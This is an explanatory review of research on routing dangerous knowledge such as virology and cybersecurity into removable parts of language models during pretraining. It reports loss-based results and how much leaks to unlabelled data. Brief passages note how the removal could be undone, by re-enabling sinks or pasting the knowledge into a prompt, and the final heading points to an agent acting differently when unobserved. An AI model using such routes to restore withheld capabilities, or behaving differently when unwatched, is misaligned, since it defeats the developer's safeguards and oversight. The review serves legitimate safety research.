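Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because the same drop costs far more compute late in training than early on. The researchers therefore trained ordinary models of four sizes on the unfiltered data and fitted a curve, $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, from compute $C$ to loss $\ell$. Solving for $C$ gives the compute that ordinary training would need to reach a given loss:

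$$\text{compute penalty} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{baseline}}}, \qquad C_{\text{equivalent}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A penalty of 38% means that ordinary training with 62% of the compute would have done equally well. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
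|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The last figure for SGTM is uncertain because the paper gives it as 5% in some places and 6% in others, and its appendix on compute penalties contains both. That appendix also attributes the penalty to the computation needed for masking, which can't be right because the figure is calculated from the loss. It measures what the model failed to learn and doesn't include any time spent on masks.

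The filtered models did better than the baseline on general text because they used the training steps freed by filtering to train on more of it. SGTM's equivalent compute on general text is therefore about 14% lower than the weak filter's, compared with 5% lower than the baseline's.

The weak filter removed every article labelled as biology and lost only 7% on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM kept the biology articles away from the retain parameters in much the same way, yet lost 38%. The likely reason is absorption, in which some of what the model learned from unlabelled medical articles settled in the removable part and was lost when that part was removed. Absorption would also explain why SGTM removed more biology than either filter, which would mean that the extra removal also takes away some knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

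Shilov and colleagues instead compare the models at equal loss on the retained subjects, and find that SGTM always has a higher loss on biology than either filter. That is true of the training curves, but it compares SGTM with filtered models at earlier points in their training. A developer would normally use the finished models, and among those the weak filter is better than SGTM on everything except biology. The 99% figure is also an extrapolation, because the smallest model behind the fitted curve used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute, so an equivalent of 1% lies outside the measured range.

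The experiment shows more clearly which parts of the mask matter. When the researchers let forget data update the output weights (the leak in the $w_2$ example), the model improved on the retained subjects, but its overall trade-off was worse than either filter's. The 2024 version had a trade-off similar to the weak filter's but used compute far less efficiently. The pattern in the main comparison also held for a second topic, military and warfare articles, with history, biography and transportation as the neighbouring subjects.

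Strict isolation has another drawback for a developer who keeps the removable part, because the model's penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion. One head and 64 hidden units per block evidently could not learn the subject well when the rest of the network could not adapt to it. A looser set-up used 256 hidden units and let all data update the embeddings and MLP output weights. Its penalty was 30% before deletion and still rose to 88% afterwards.

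### Giving memorised text its own neurons

Stricter masks don't fix the other problem that Ghosal and colleagues found in 2025, which is that most of the network learns nothing from the routed text. This is a loss when the text is a memorised passage, because a model can learn grammar and plot from a repeated story just as it can from any other, and the developer wants to remove only the model's ability to recite it.

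Searching for the responsible neurons after ordinary training did not work well either. One search technique removed memorised strings of random tokens without much harm, but it did poorly on memorised stories. *Memorization Sinks* explains that a network memorises natural text by adjusting features it already uses for language in general. The paper proves that, in a simplified linear model, gradient descent is biased towards this shared solution over one that stores memorised text separately, because the shared solution needs smaller weights.

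Their alternative, which uses no gradient masks, shares 70% of each MLP layer's neurons among all texts and sets the rest aside as a pool of "sinks". Each text has an identifier, such as a hash of its tokens, that determines which 30% of the pool is active whenever that text appears. The shared neurons learn from every text as usual. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

The shared neurons are free to memorise text too, but memorised text ends up in the sinks because updates on other text interfere with it less there. Each time a passage recurs, the model learns it a little better, and each update on other text partly erases what was learned. Suppose a passage appears in 128 of 10,000 training steps. The other 9,872 updates all affect the shared neurons, but only about 2,960 affect any one of the passage's sinks, because each sink is on for only 30% of other texts. The passage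 therefore survives best in the sinks, and once they predict it well, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it. General patterns aren't erased in this way, because other texts reinforce them. Switching the sinks on and off also prevents co-adaptation, since no particular sink is always available to the shared neurons.

On the children's stories, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated texts fell to almost zero. Deleting the sinks left a model whose loss on those texts was about 66% of that of a model that had not memorised them, so much of the memorisation remained. This model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary one, and better than a model never trained on the repeated stories. Results were similar for models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on web text with some repeated stories mixed in, where deleting the sinks closed at least half of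 the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

The method depends on consistent identifiers. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it isolated memorised text much less well at 50%. It also isolated memorised text poorly when 70% of the pool was active for each text. The theory predicts this, because the sinks then receive nearly as much interference as the shared neurons.

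### Removing one article out of six million

Deleting the pool removes all the memorised text at once, but a publisher may want only one article removed. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave every source its own small set of sinks. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia for seven passes, about 32 billion tokens, and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. Each article's title seeded a random choice of 100 sinks.

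With these numbers, about 75,000 articles share each sink, so no neuron belongs to a single article. The combination of sinks identifies an article, and two articles have only 1.25 sinks in common on average.

The model compares each prompt with all the articles and switches on the sinks of the closest match. A developer can make the model unlearn an article without changing any weights by blocking that article's combination of sinks. The model then uses the sinks of the next-closest article.

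The researchers turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They compared the results with a model retrained without the target articles:

- Blocking an article's sinks sharply reduced the ratio for facts that the retrained model didn't know either.
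- Facts that the retrained model could still work out from other knowledge survived, as did facts that appear in several articles.
- Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the targeted ones.

So the method removes knowledge by source, although Roland and colleagues describe it as isolating individual facts. A developer can't remove just one fact from an article, and blocking one article doesn't remove a fact that other articles also contain.

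A second experiment mixed a larger source, the seven Harry Potter books, into web text that the researchers had grouped by topic into 5,000 clusters. Given the opening words of the first book, the model continued with Hogwarts and Madame Maxime when the books' sinks were on, and with a city council meeting when they were off. With the sinks off, the model matched one that had never trained on the books, both in its loss on their text and in how quickly it relearned them. By contrast, ten steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo a method applied after training.

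These tests show that the shared neurons hold little that is specific to the source. But the source's knowledge is still in the model, and anyone with the weights and the code can switch the right sinks back on, because the title is the seed that selects them. If the weights are public, the developer would have to set the sinks to zero permanently. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option, but their experiments only switch sinks off. Permanent deletion would not scale to many requests, because each one removes 1.25% of the pool. After deletions for 80 randomly chosen articles, about 63% of the sinks would be gone, and every other article would have lost a similar share of its own.

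The model seems to lose little general ability, but the evidence is limited. It averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, against 55.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. Both models were weak enough that a real difference could be hard to see. On Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, they scored 53% and 51%.

### One subject or many sources

The two designs suit opposite kinds of knowledge. Sinks collect knowledge found in only one source, while knowledge repeated across many sources moves into the shared neurons. This suits privacy and copyright requests, but it would fail for a dangerous subject such as virology, because thousands of papers repeat the same core knowledge, which would end up in the neurons that the developer keeps. Treating the whole subject as one source might help, as it did for Harry Potter, but it may work less well for virology because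 cells and proteins matter elsewhere in a web corpus and wizards' names rarely do.

SGTM blocks labelled biology from the retain parameters no matter how often a fact recurs, rather than relying on interference. Roland and colleagues think this kind of restriction may be important for isolating a capability. But every subject needs its own part of the network. At 64 hidden units per source, 6 million articles would take 384 million units in every layer.

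The evidence on both sides comes from Spanish and Wikipedia biology, which are proxies for weapons knowledge. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, which Shilov and colleagues think is probably a larger share than truly hazardous text would be. They measured only loss, because a 254-million-parameter model is too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. A model with high loss on biology articles might still succeed at a biological task, and a user could paste the missing information into the prompt. Roland and colleagues have since moved to real dual-use subjects and to 5 billion parameters, but they too report loss.

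The open problems with the sinks are more practical. The developer has to define the sources before pretraining, and Ghosal and colleagues have no method for handling a request that doesn't match those divisions. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through.

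## Can one training run yield a model whose capabilities can be switched on and off?

A developer might want to offer advanced virology capabilities to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and withhold them from everyone else. Data filtering would need a separate training run for each combination of subjects. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a pretraining method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that produces all the combinations in one run. Each sensitive subject gets a small module that the developer can switch on or off after training.

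### A shared core and small modules

GRAM changes only the MLP layers of a transformer. Each layer has one large core MLP, which is always on, and a much smaller MLP, the auxiliary module, for every sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the core adds 0.5 to one entry of the residual stream, the virology module adds 0.2 and the cybersecurity module adds −0.1. The layer then adds 0.5 with both modules off, 0.7 with only virology on, and 0.6 with both on.

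Attention layers, embeddings and all other shared weights count as core parameters. During training, each batch comes either from general-purpose "core" data or from one subject's auxiliary data, and the batch's label determines which parameters are used and which are updated.

| Batch | Runs in the forward pass | Learns in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Core data | Core, plus one random module with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ | Everything that ran |
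| Virology data | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |

The auxiliary spread, $p_{\text{as}}$, is the probability that the core also learns from a given virology batch, and it controls a trade-off between isolation and performance. At 0, only the module learns from virology text, so the core doesn't learn even general lessons about scientific writing from it. Raising the probability to 1 lets the core learn from every virology batch, but more of the subject then ends up outside the module.

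The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$ or core robustness, sets how often training switches on a random module for a core batch. This addresses the co-adaptation problem by exposing the core to general text both with and without a module. Shilov and colleagues switched the removable part off on labelled retain data because they planned to delete it, but a GRAM model must handle general text well with its modules on or off. If a module never ran on general text, its output there would be arbitrary and would disturb the core, but if some module always ran, the core would come to depend on having one.

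### Measuring capability in training time

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. Their baseline is an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the baseline had completed when it reached the same loss as the model under test.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text is 3.0 at step 5,000 and 2.8 at the end. A model with a loss of 3.0 then has a compute ratio of 0.5, and one with a loss of 2.8 has a ratio of 1. For models that beat the baseline, the researchers fit a power law to the baseline's losses and extend the curve. If the curve reaches 2.61 at step 20,000, a model with that loss has a ratio of 2.

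An ideal model would score at least 1 on subjects that are switched on and 0 on subjects that are switched off. This ratio corresponds to 1 minus Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty, although their curve came from models of four sizes and the one used here comes from training at a single model size.

The ratio compares a finished model with a baseline that is still partway through training. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training usually reduces the loss, but at the halfway point the baseline has not yet reached that stage. A separate run of half the length, with its own final learning-rate decay, would probably beat a model that scores 0.5.

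### Switching story topics on and off

The simplest test used Simple Stories, about 2 million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave modules to four topics (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) and treated the other 44 as core data. They pretrained a model with 26 million parameters and compared it with five filtered models, one trained on the core topics alone and four each trained on the core topics plus one of the others.

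GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics that were switched on, compared with 0.96 for the filtered models. The scores were 0.94 and 0.96 on the core topics, and 0.77 and 0.78 on the removed topics. Switching a module off also changed what the model wrote. When given the opening of a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a whirring sound before dawn, the model continued with a small glowing alien if its alien module was on. With the module off, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields.

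Scores of 0.77 and 0.78 are high for topics a model isn't supposed to know. Roland and colleagues found that scores varied widely by topic. With every module off, GRAM scored 0.61 on deadlines but 0.90 on bygone eras. The model trained only on core topics also scored 0.90 on bygone eras, presumably because a model can learn most of what those stories require from the other stories.

The researchers varied both probabilities on the same stories. Raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the score on the core from 0.90 to 0.97 and on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 0, the core scored 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 1, the score with all modules off fell to 0.79, because the core had never trained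 alone. The researchers recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for $p_{\text{as}}$ and 0.2 to 0.5 for $p_{\text{cr}}$.

Increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20, while holding the total share of auxiliary data at 20%, left the core score at about 0.88 and the scores on removed topics between 0.65 and 0.74. The separation therefore persisted, at least for story topics in a very small model.

### Why the core matters

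DEMix, a 2021 design by Gururangan and colleagues, has a separate full-sized expert for each domain and no core expert shared across domains. A document's label selects one expert, so a court opinion trains the legal expert and the shared attention layers, but no other expert.

This works when every domain has plenty of text. Gururangan and colleagues gave each of their eight domains an equal share of training. With 125 million parameters per processor, their model had an average perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 18.4, against 19.9 for an ordinary model trained on the same balanced mixture. At 1.3 billion parameters per processor, the advantage disappeared, with their model at 13.8 and the ordinary one at 13.6.

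Sensitive subjects are usually a small part of the data. A DEMix expert for one of 48 story topics has to learn all the English its layers use from that topic alone, while a GRAM module only has to add what the core lacks. In Roland and colleagues' test on Simple Stories, DEMix scored 0.18 on retained topics.

DEMix also scored only 0.25 on the core topics. A shortage of text can't explain this, because the core expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics. Part of the reason may be that DEMix gives every expert the same number of neurons, whether it covers 44 topics or one. The researchers left DEMix out of their larger experiments.

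### Four real subjects in one model

For a more realistic test, the researchers pretrained a model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens, or about 0.25% of the data, for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary code. The general papers had the same format as the specialist ones, so that the modules would have to learn the subject and not just the layout of a scientific paper. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP.

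The table shows Roland and colleagues' compute ratios, averaged over the profile with all modules off and the four profiles with a single module on. The adapter method trains a model on core data only, then freezes it and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each subject.

| Method | Core data | Subjects that are on | Subjects that are off | Full training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 5 |
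| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Core-only model with adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1 |

GRAM removed the subjects about as well as filtering did, and the removal held up nearly as well when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing material. The whole GRAM run used the same compute as one ordinary run, which accounts for the fivefold saving. With fewer profiles the saving shrinks, to half the compute for two versions and nothing for one. The four modules add 40% to the MLP parameters that the developer must store, but each active module adds only 10% to the MLP parameters in use.

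The average for removed subjects hides large differences. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. So with the cybersecurity module off, it still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline had three quarters of the way through training. The core-only model with just the virology adapter scored almost as high on cybersecurity, at 0.72. It had never trained on the cybersecurity set, so most of the remaining ability must come from general text and code. Lisp is easier to remove because its syntax is so unlike that of other languages. GRAM's scores on these three subjects and the overall average imply about 0.7 for virology when its module is off.

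GRAM scored higher than filtering on the subjects that were switched on (0.97 against 0.82), but this is weak evidence that GRAM is better. Large batches did not fit in memory, so Roland and colleagues processed each one in pieces and added up the gradients. Each update mixed different kinds of data for the baseline but used only one kind for the other methods at this size, which lowers scores on rare subjects. To compensate in GRAM, they sampled Lisp four times as often as normal and the other subjects three times as often. They also suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four subjects, whereas each filtered model was trained on at most one.

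The extra sampling makes the removal more surprising. With $p_{\text{as}}$ at 0.5 and triple sampling, the core learned from about one and a half times as many virology batches as in ordinary training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general-purpose weights as frozen on such text, which would correspond to a $p_{\text{as}}$ of 0. The separation in the 800-million-parameter model can't have come from shielding the core alone. A likely explanation is that the virology module was on whenever the core trained on virology and already accounted for much of the subject-specific error, so the core had less left to learn.

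A developer can also partly turn on a module by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. The model's score on the module's subject rises steadily with that number, while its score on core data hardly changes.

### Adapters do about as well

The adapter results weaken the case for GRAM, because adapters are a simpler way to get the same saving. If the labels cover all the sensitive text, deleting the adapters leaves a model that never trained on any of it. The developer can also add an adapter for a new subject later, whereas GRAM's modules have to be in place before pretraining.

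Roland and colleagues reported in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper that the method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The method showed no such advantage in the later experiments on the four subjects, in which the researchers tuned the data mixture for the adapters.

The architecture of the add-on seems to matter little. At 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM modules as LoRA adapters, and also replaced the usual adapters with small MLPs. Neither change affected the scores much. It matters more whether the sensitive data is included throughout pretraining or introduced in a separate phase afterwards.

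This test suited adapters because it used only 40 million tokens per subject and a single pass through them. Adapters may lack the capacity for much larger subjects. On Simple Stories, where the sensitive topics were a larger share of the data, adapters scored 0.84 on the core and GRAM scored 0.94. GRAM also removed considerably more than either adapters or filtering when half the labels were missing.

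### Turning on several modules at once

A clearer difference appears when one user needs several subjects. Four switches give 16 possible profiles, but GRAM trains with at most one module on at a time. Roland and colleagues tested the model with all four on.

| | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | Adapters, virology on | Adapters, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core data | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
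| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

Adding the adapters together damaged even the model's general abilities. GRAM lost much less, although its fall from 0.96 to 0.90 on core data suggests that combining modules still does some harm. The researchers don't know why GRAM does better. One possibility is that each adapter separately learns something useful to all four subjects, such as the style of technical writing, and the model then applies the same correction four times. GRAM may avoid this because its core can learn the shared part once.

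These results cover six of the 16 profiles: none on, each one on alone, and all four on. Combinations of two or three still need testing, because combining settings sometimes caused problems with a different kind of switch. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) adapted a model with 1.7 billion parameters so they could reduce the capacity of individual weight matrices for each user. They searched for settings that suppressed hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then combined those settings. The suppression generally survived, but settings that did little harm separately could together damage fluency and performance on other subjects.

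Two restrictions that each leave a model's answer unchanged can change it when combined, because an answer changes only when its lead over the alternatives disappears. If the right answer leads by 1 point and each restriction cuts that lead by 0.6, either restriction alone leaves it ahead, but both together leave it 0.2 behind. Vanagas and colleagues prove that tests of single restrictions can't put a limit on the damage from combining them. This should be less of a problem for GRAM when a developer switches several modules off, because the core trains alone on most general batches (80% of them in the 800-million-parameter model). But switching several modules on uses combinations the model has never trained with.

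### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, increasing the data in proportion, from about 1 billion core tokens to 99 billion. They kept virology on and switched off the other three subjects. The figures from Roland and colleagues for five of the sizes are:

| Parameters | Off, filtering | Off, GRAM | Core data, GRAM | Virology on, GRAM | Runs |
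|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.51 | 1 |

Removal improves with model size. GRAM's results stay close to those of filtering, as do the adapter method's, which end at 0.41. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which a filtered model can pick up from other text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject and so lose more when that subject is filtered out.

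The trend is relative to a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Their blog post also describes the widening gap as a gap in virology, but the subjects removed in this series were Lisp, cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

The virology score of 1.51 at 5 billion parameters would mean that GRAM had learned as much as the baseline would with about 50% more training. Roland and colleagues regard the score as an artifact of their settings. At that size they switched every method to updates that mix different kinds of data, but they forgot to adjust GRAM's sampling, which still favoured the sensitive subjects. A single test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without extra sampling, mixed updates raised GRAM's score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left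 removal almost unchanged. The researchers expect better settings to bring the 5-billion-parameter score close to filtering's 1.01, but they have not confirmed this with another run. They trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so they could not estimate how much scores vary between runs at those sizes.

### After pretraining

GRAM has not been tested at the scale of commercial models. Anthropic has not applied it to any version of Claude and isn't sure that it ever will. But in a July 2026 statement on open-weights models, Anthropic mentioned the research as a possible way to make them safer. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. With a hosted model, the developer can keep the modules on the server and use its systems to control which ones each user gets.

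No one has shown what instruction tuning and reinforcement learning do to a GRAM model. If a developer runs these stages with the modules on, the core may come to rely on them. Running them with the modules off may change the core so that the modules no longer work properly with it when they are switched back on.

Later work starts from models that have already finished pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used mixture-of-experts models, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They copied the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakened the originals. In further training, hazardous text updated only the copies, while general text updated only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms trained the router to send hazardous tokens to the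 copies. They then deleted the copies and applied a light round of post-hoc unlearning to the remaining model.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the hazardous experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, by 48.4 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test, changed by less than 3 points. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary post-training data, the WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best of the nine unlearning methods Jin and colleagues compared went from 44.1% to 78.3%. They reattach the hazardous experts for post-training and delete them again before release. The result is therefore encouraging for a developer's own post-training, but it is weaker evidence about outsiders fine-tuning the published model, which lacks those experts.

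Ward and colleagues applied routing to models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. They started from ordinary pretrained models, so they did not test whether a separation made in pretraining would survive.

Roland and colleagues, like Shilov and colleagues, measured only loss, so neither group tested performance on practical tasks. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which tests switchable experts for different users, distinguishes whether a module is really off from whether it improves performance when it is on, since a switch can work perfectly even if the module it controls makes no difference to the task.

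A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge itself. In a LessWrong discussion of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful if models could learn continually and rederive what the developer had removed. Another replied that a user would then have to supply a lot of virology information in the prompt, which would take more compute and give the developer of a hosted model a chance to notice. That defence doesn't extend to open-weight models, because nobody monitors their prompts.

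## Why does routing some labelled examples also catch unlabelled ones?

If a developer finds half the hazardous documents in a training set and filters them out, the model still trains on the other half. If the developer instead routes the labelled half to a removable part of the network, much of what the model learns from the unlabelled half tends to end up there too. This effect, called absorption, is the main advantage of routing over filtering, because no classifier finds everything. Results from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning point to absorption, but its cause is less certain.

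### The hypothesis

Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation in three steps:

1. Training on labelled examples creates features in the removable part that are useful beyond those examples. A neuron that learns from labelled stories about forests will also respond to forests in unlabelled stories.
2. The whole network runs in the forward pass, so these features contribute to predictions on the unlabelled stories and reduce the error there.
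3. Because less error remains, the rest of the network gets only a weak signal to learn the same features.

In the network with two weights, the output is $w_1 + w_2$, the target is 1, and the developer routes labelled examples to $w_2$. Suppose routed training has brought $w_2$ to 0.9 while $w_1$ is still 0. The error on an unlabelled example is then only 0.1. Unlabelled examples update both weights equally, so training on them ends with $w_1$ at 0.05 and $w_2$ at 0.95, instead of both at 0.5. Deleting $w_2$ then leaves an output of 0.05.

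This result depends on the labelled examples coming first. In pretraining, labelled and unlabelled examples usually arrive mixed together, and the network starts out knowing nothing. If a fraction $f$ of the examples has labels, $w_2$ learns from every example and $w_1$ only from the unlabelled ones. So $w_1$ grows at $1-f$ times the rate of $w_2$, and training ends at

$$w_1 = \frac{1-f}{2-f}$$

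With half the examples labelled, $w_1$ ends at a third, so a third of the capability remains after the deletion. Filtering would do worse, because it would train an ordinary model on the unlabelled half until its output reached 1.

A real network might separate the two more sharply because of a feedback loop that this example lacks. Suppose that, on a story about a forest, a neuron in the removable part has an activation of 0.9 and a neuron elsewhere has an activation of 0.1. A weight's gradient scales with its incoming activation, so for the same error signal, the weight on the first neuron's output gets an update nine times as large as the weight on the second's. The neuron that already responds to forests therefore learns more from each new forest story and responds more strongly over time. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may amplify the features that cause it.

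Unlabelled examples may therefore produce smaller updates, and the part of the network that the developer keeps may also receive a smaller share of each update. Ward and colleagues call the reduction in size "inoculation" and use "absorption" only for the change in share. Most experiments can't separate the two effects, because they measure only how much of a capability remains after deletion, which depends on both.

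### Stories about forests

The first test used the 28-million-parameter story model, pretrained from scratch. Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the stories about trees and forests and treated the rest as retain stories. They trained at least five models for each setting. Whenever labels were missing, routing and deletion raised the loss on forest stories by more than filtering did. The loss stayed higher than with filtering after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories.

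They ran the same test on DEMix, which has a separate expert for each domain. In each layer, one expert trained on the labelled forest stories and another on everything else. With incomplete labels, deleting the forest expert and using the general one lowered the loss on forest stories, because the general expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

The hypothesis predicts this failure in DEMix. Only one expert per layer runs on a given story, so a feature in the forest expert can't reduce the error on an unlabelled story, and the general expert has to learn the feature too. But the comparison is not a clean test, because the forest expert was also short of training text, and deleting a weak expert would look harmless even if the hypothesis were wrong.

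Some of the routed models' success with missing labels may have come from training in reverse rather than from absorption. For the words most typical of forest stories, the labelled examples trained the original neurons in reverse, with a mask weight of −0.75. In the two-weight network with half the examples labelled, that mask lowers the final value of $w_1$ from 0.33 to 0.11, because the labelled examples partly undo what the unlabelled ones teach $w_1$.

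### Where unlabelled examples send their updates

Shilov and colleagues' method, SGTM, gives cleaner evidence because its masks block updates to the retained parameters and never reverse them. The team looked for absorption directly in the gradients of a 64-million-parameter model they had pretrained on English and Spanish children's stories.

The researchers gave the trained model new stories in both languages, treating them as unlabelled by switching off all masks. For each story, they computed the relative gradient norm, $|\nabla_\theta|/|\theta|$, separately for the removable and the retained parameters. This norm is the length of the gradient divided by the length of the parameter vector.

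Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the retained ones, and the reverse was true for English stories. The removable parameters also got a much stronger gradient signal from Spanish than from English. Shilov and colleagues call this empirical evidence for absorption, and it does show that the separation affects where the gradients from new Spanish text go.

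The retained parameters fit the hypothesis less well. Their gradients were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish, so it is unclear why they learn so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, but they leave measuring it to future work. Large updates that point in different directions from story to story could mostly cancel out, leaving the parameters little changed.

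The measurement has two further weaknesses. First, a relative norm can be high in a small part of the network even if most of the gradient goes elsewhere. For example, a gradient of length 0.1 on parameters of length 1 has a relative norm of 0.1, while a gradient of length 0.5 on parameters of length 10 has a relative norm of only 0.05. Second, the model had already trained with complete labels, so it had developed its separation before it saw the unlabelled stories. The harder case is a run that includes unlabelled Spanish from the start, before any separation exists to guide it.

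### Measuring the leak

Shilov and colleagues did train models on that harder case, and measured how much the retained parameters had learned from the unlabelled Spanish. They first pretrained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens in the training data to the loss on Spanish. They then deleted the removable part of an SGTM model, measured its Spanish loss and read the equivalent number of tokens off the curve. They define leakage as

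$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%.

Filtering always has a leakage of 100%, because the model learns normally from every token that the filter misses. To match this SGTM run on Spanish, a filter could have missed only about one in 740 of the 718 million Spanish tokens.

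At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage of 2% on that 40% comes to only about 5.7 million ordinary tokens, roughly what a filter that misses 0.8% of the Spanish would let through.

Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The removable part stayed at one attention head and 64 MLP hidden units per layer, a smaller share of the larger models, so extra capacity there can't explain the drop. But the largest model also trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so the trend could come from longer training as much as from size. All of these models are also far smaller than any that a developer would deploy.

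The leakage figures may be somewhat too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which inflates the loss without removing much knowledge. For their main results, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this after training by fitting one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. They did not apply the correction when measuring leakage, to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

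A classifier can also mislabel English stories as Spanish. Filtering throws those stories away, while SGTM uses them to train only the removable part. When the researchers varied both kinds of error, SGTM was clearly better than filtering at removing Spanish in most settings where the classifier missed some of it. The advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. SGTM was usually worse at English, though the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse.

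### Half the labels on real subjects

Roland and colleagues tested the effect on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They pretrained 400-million-parameter models and hid the labels of half the training data, including half the general text. Filtering and the adapter method treated all unlabelled data as general text. GRAM, which gives each subject its own module, ran and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch.

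With all modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the four subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. A ratio of 0.85 means that the model still predicted specialist text as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Both figures are higher than the 0.92 that filtering reached with complete labels. Roland and colleagues suggest that some of what a model learns from specialist text carries over to general text.

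A filter that misses half of a subject achieves little, as the high score for half-labelled filtering shows. The model learns much the same facts from the unlabelled half as it would have learned from the half that was removed. Adapters fail for a similar reason, since the core model learns from the unlabelled specialist text before any adapter is added.

Roland and colleagues had to change GRAM's usual design to achieve this. They shrank each module from about 10% of the width of the ordinary MLP to 1.25%, and the core to 95%. They don't explain why smaller modules worked better. Large modules may learn too much general language when they run on all the unlabelled text, so that deleting them does more harm. If so, a developer would need to know roughly how complete the labels are before choosing the module size.

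### An agent that can see when nobody is checking

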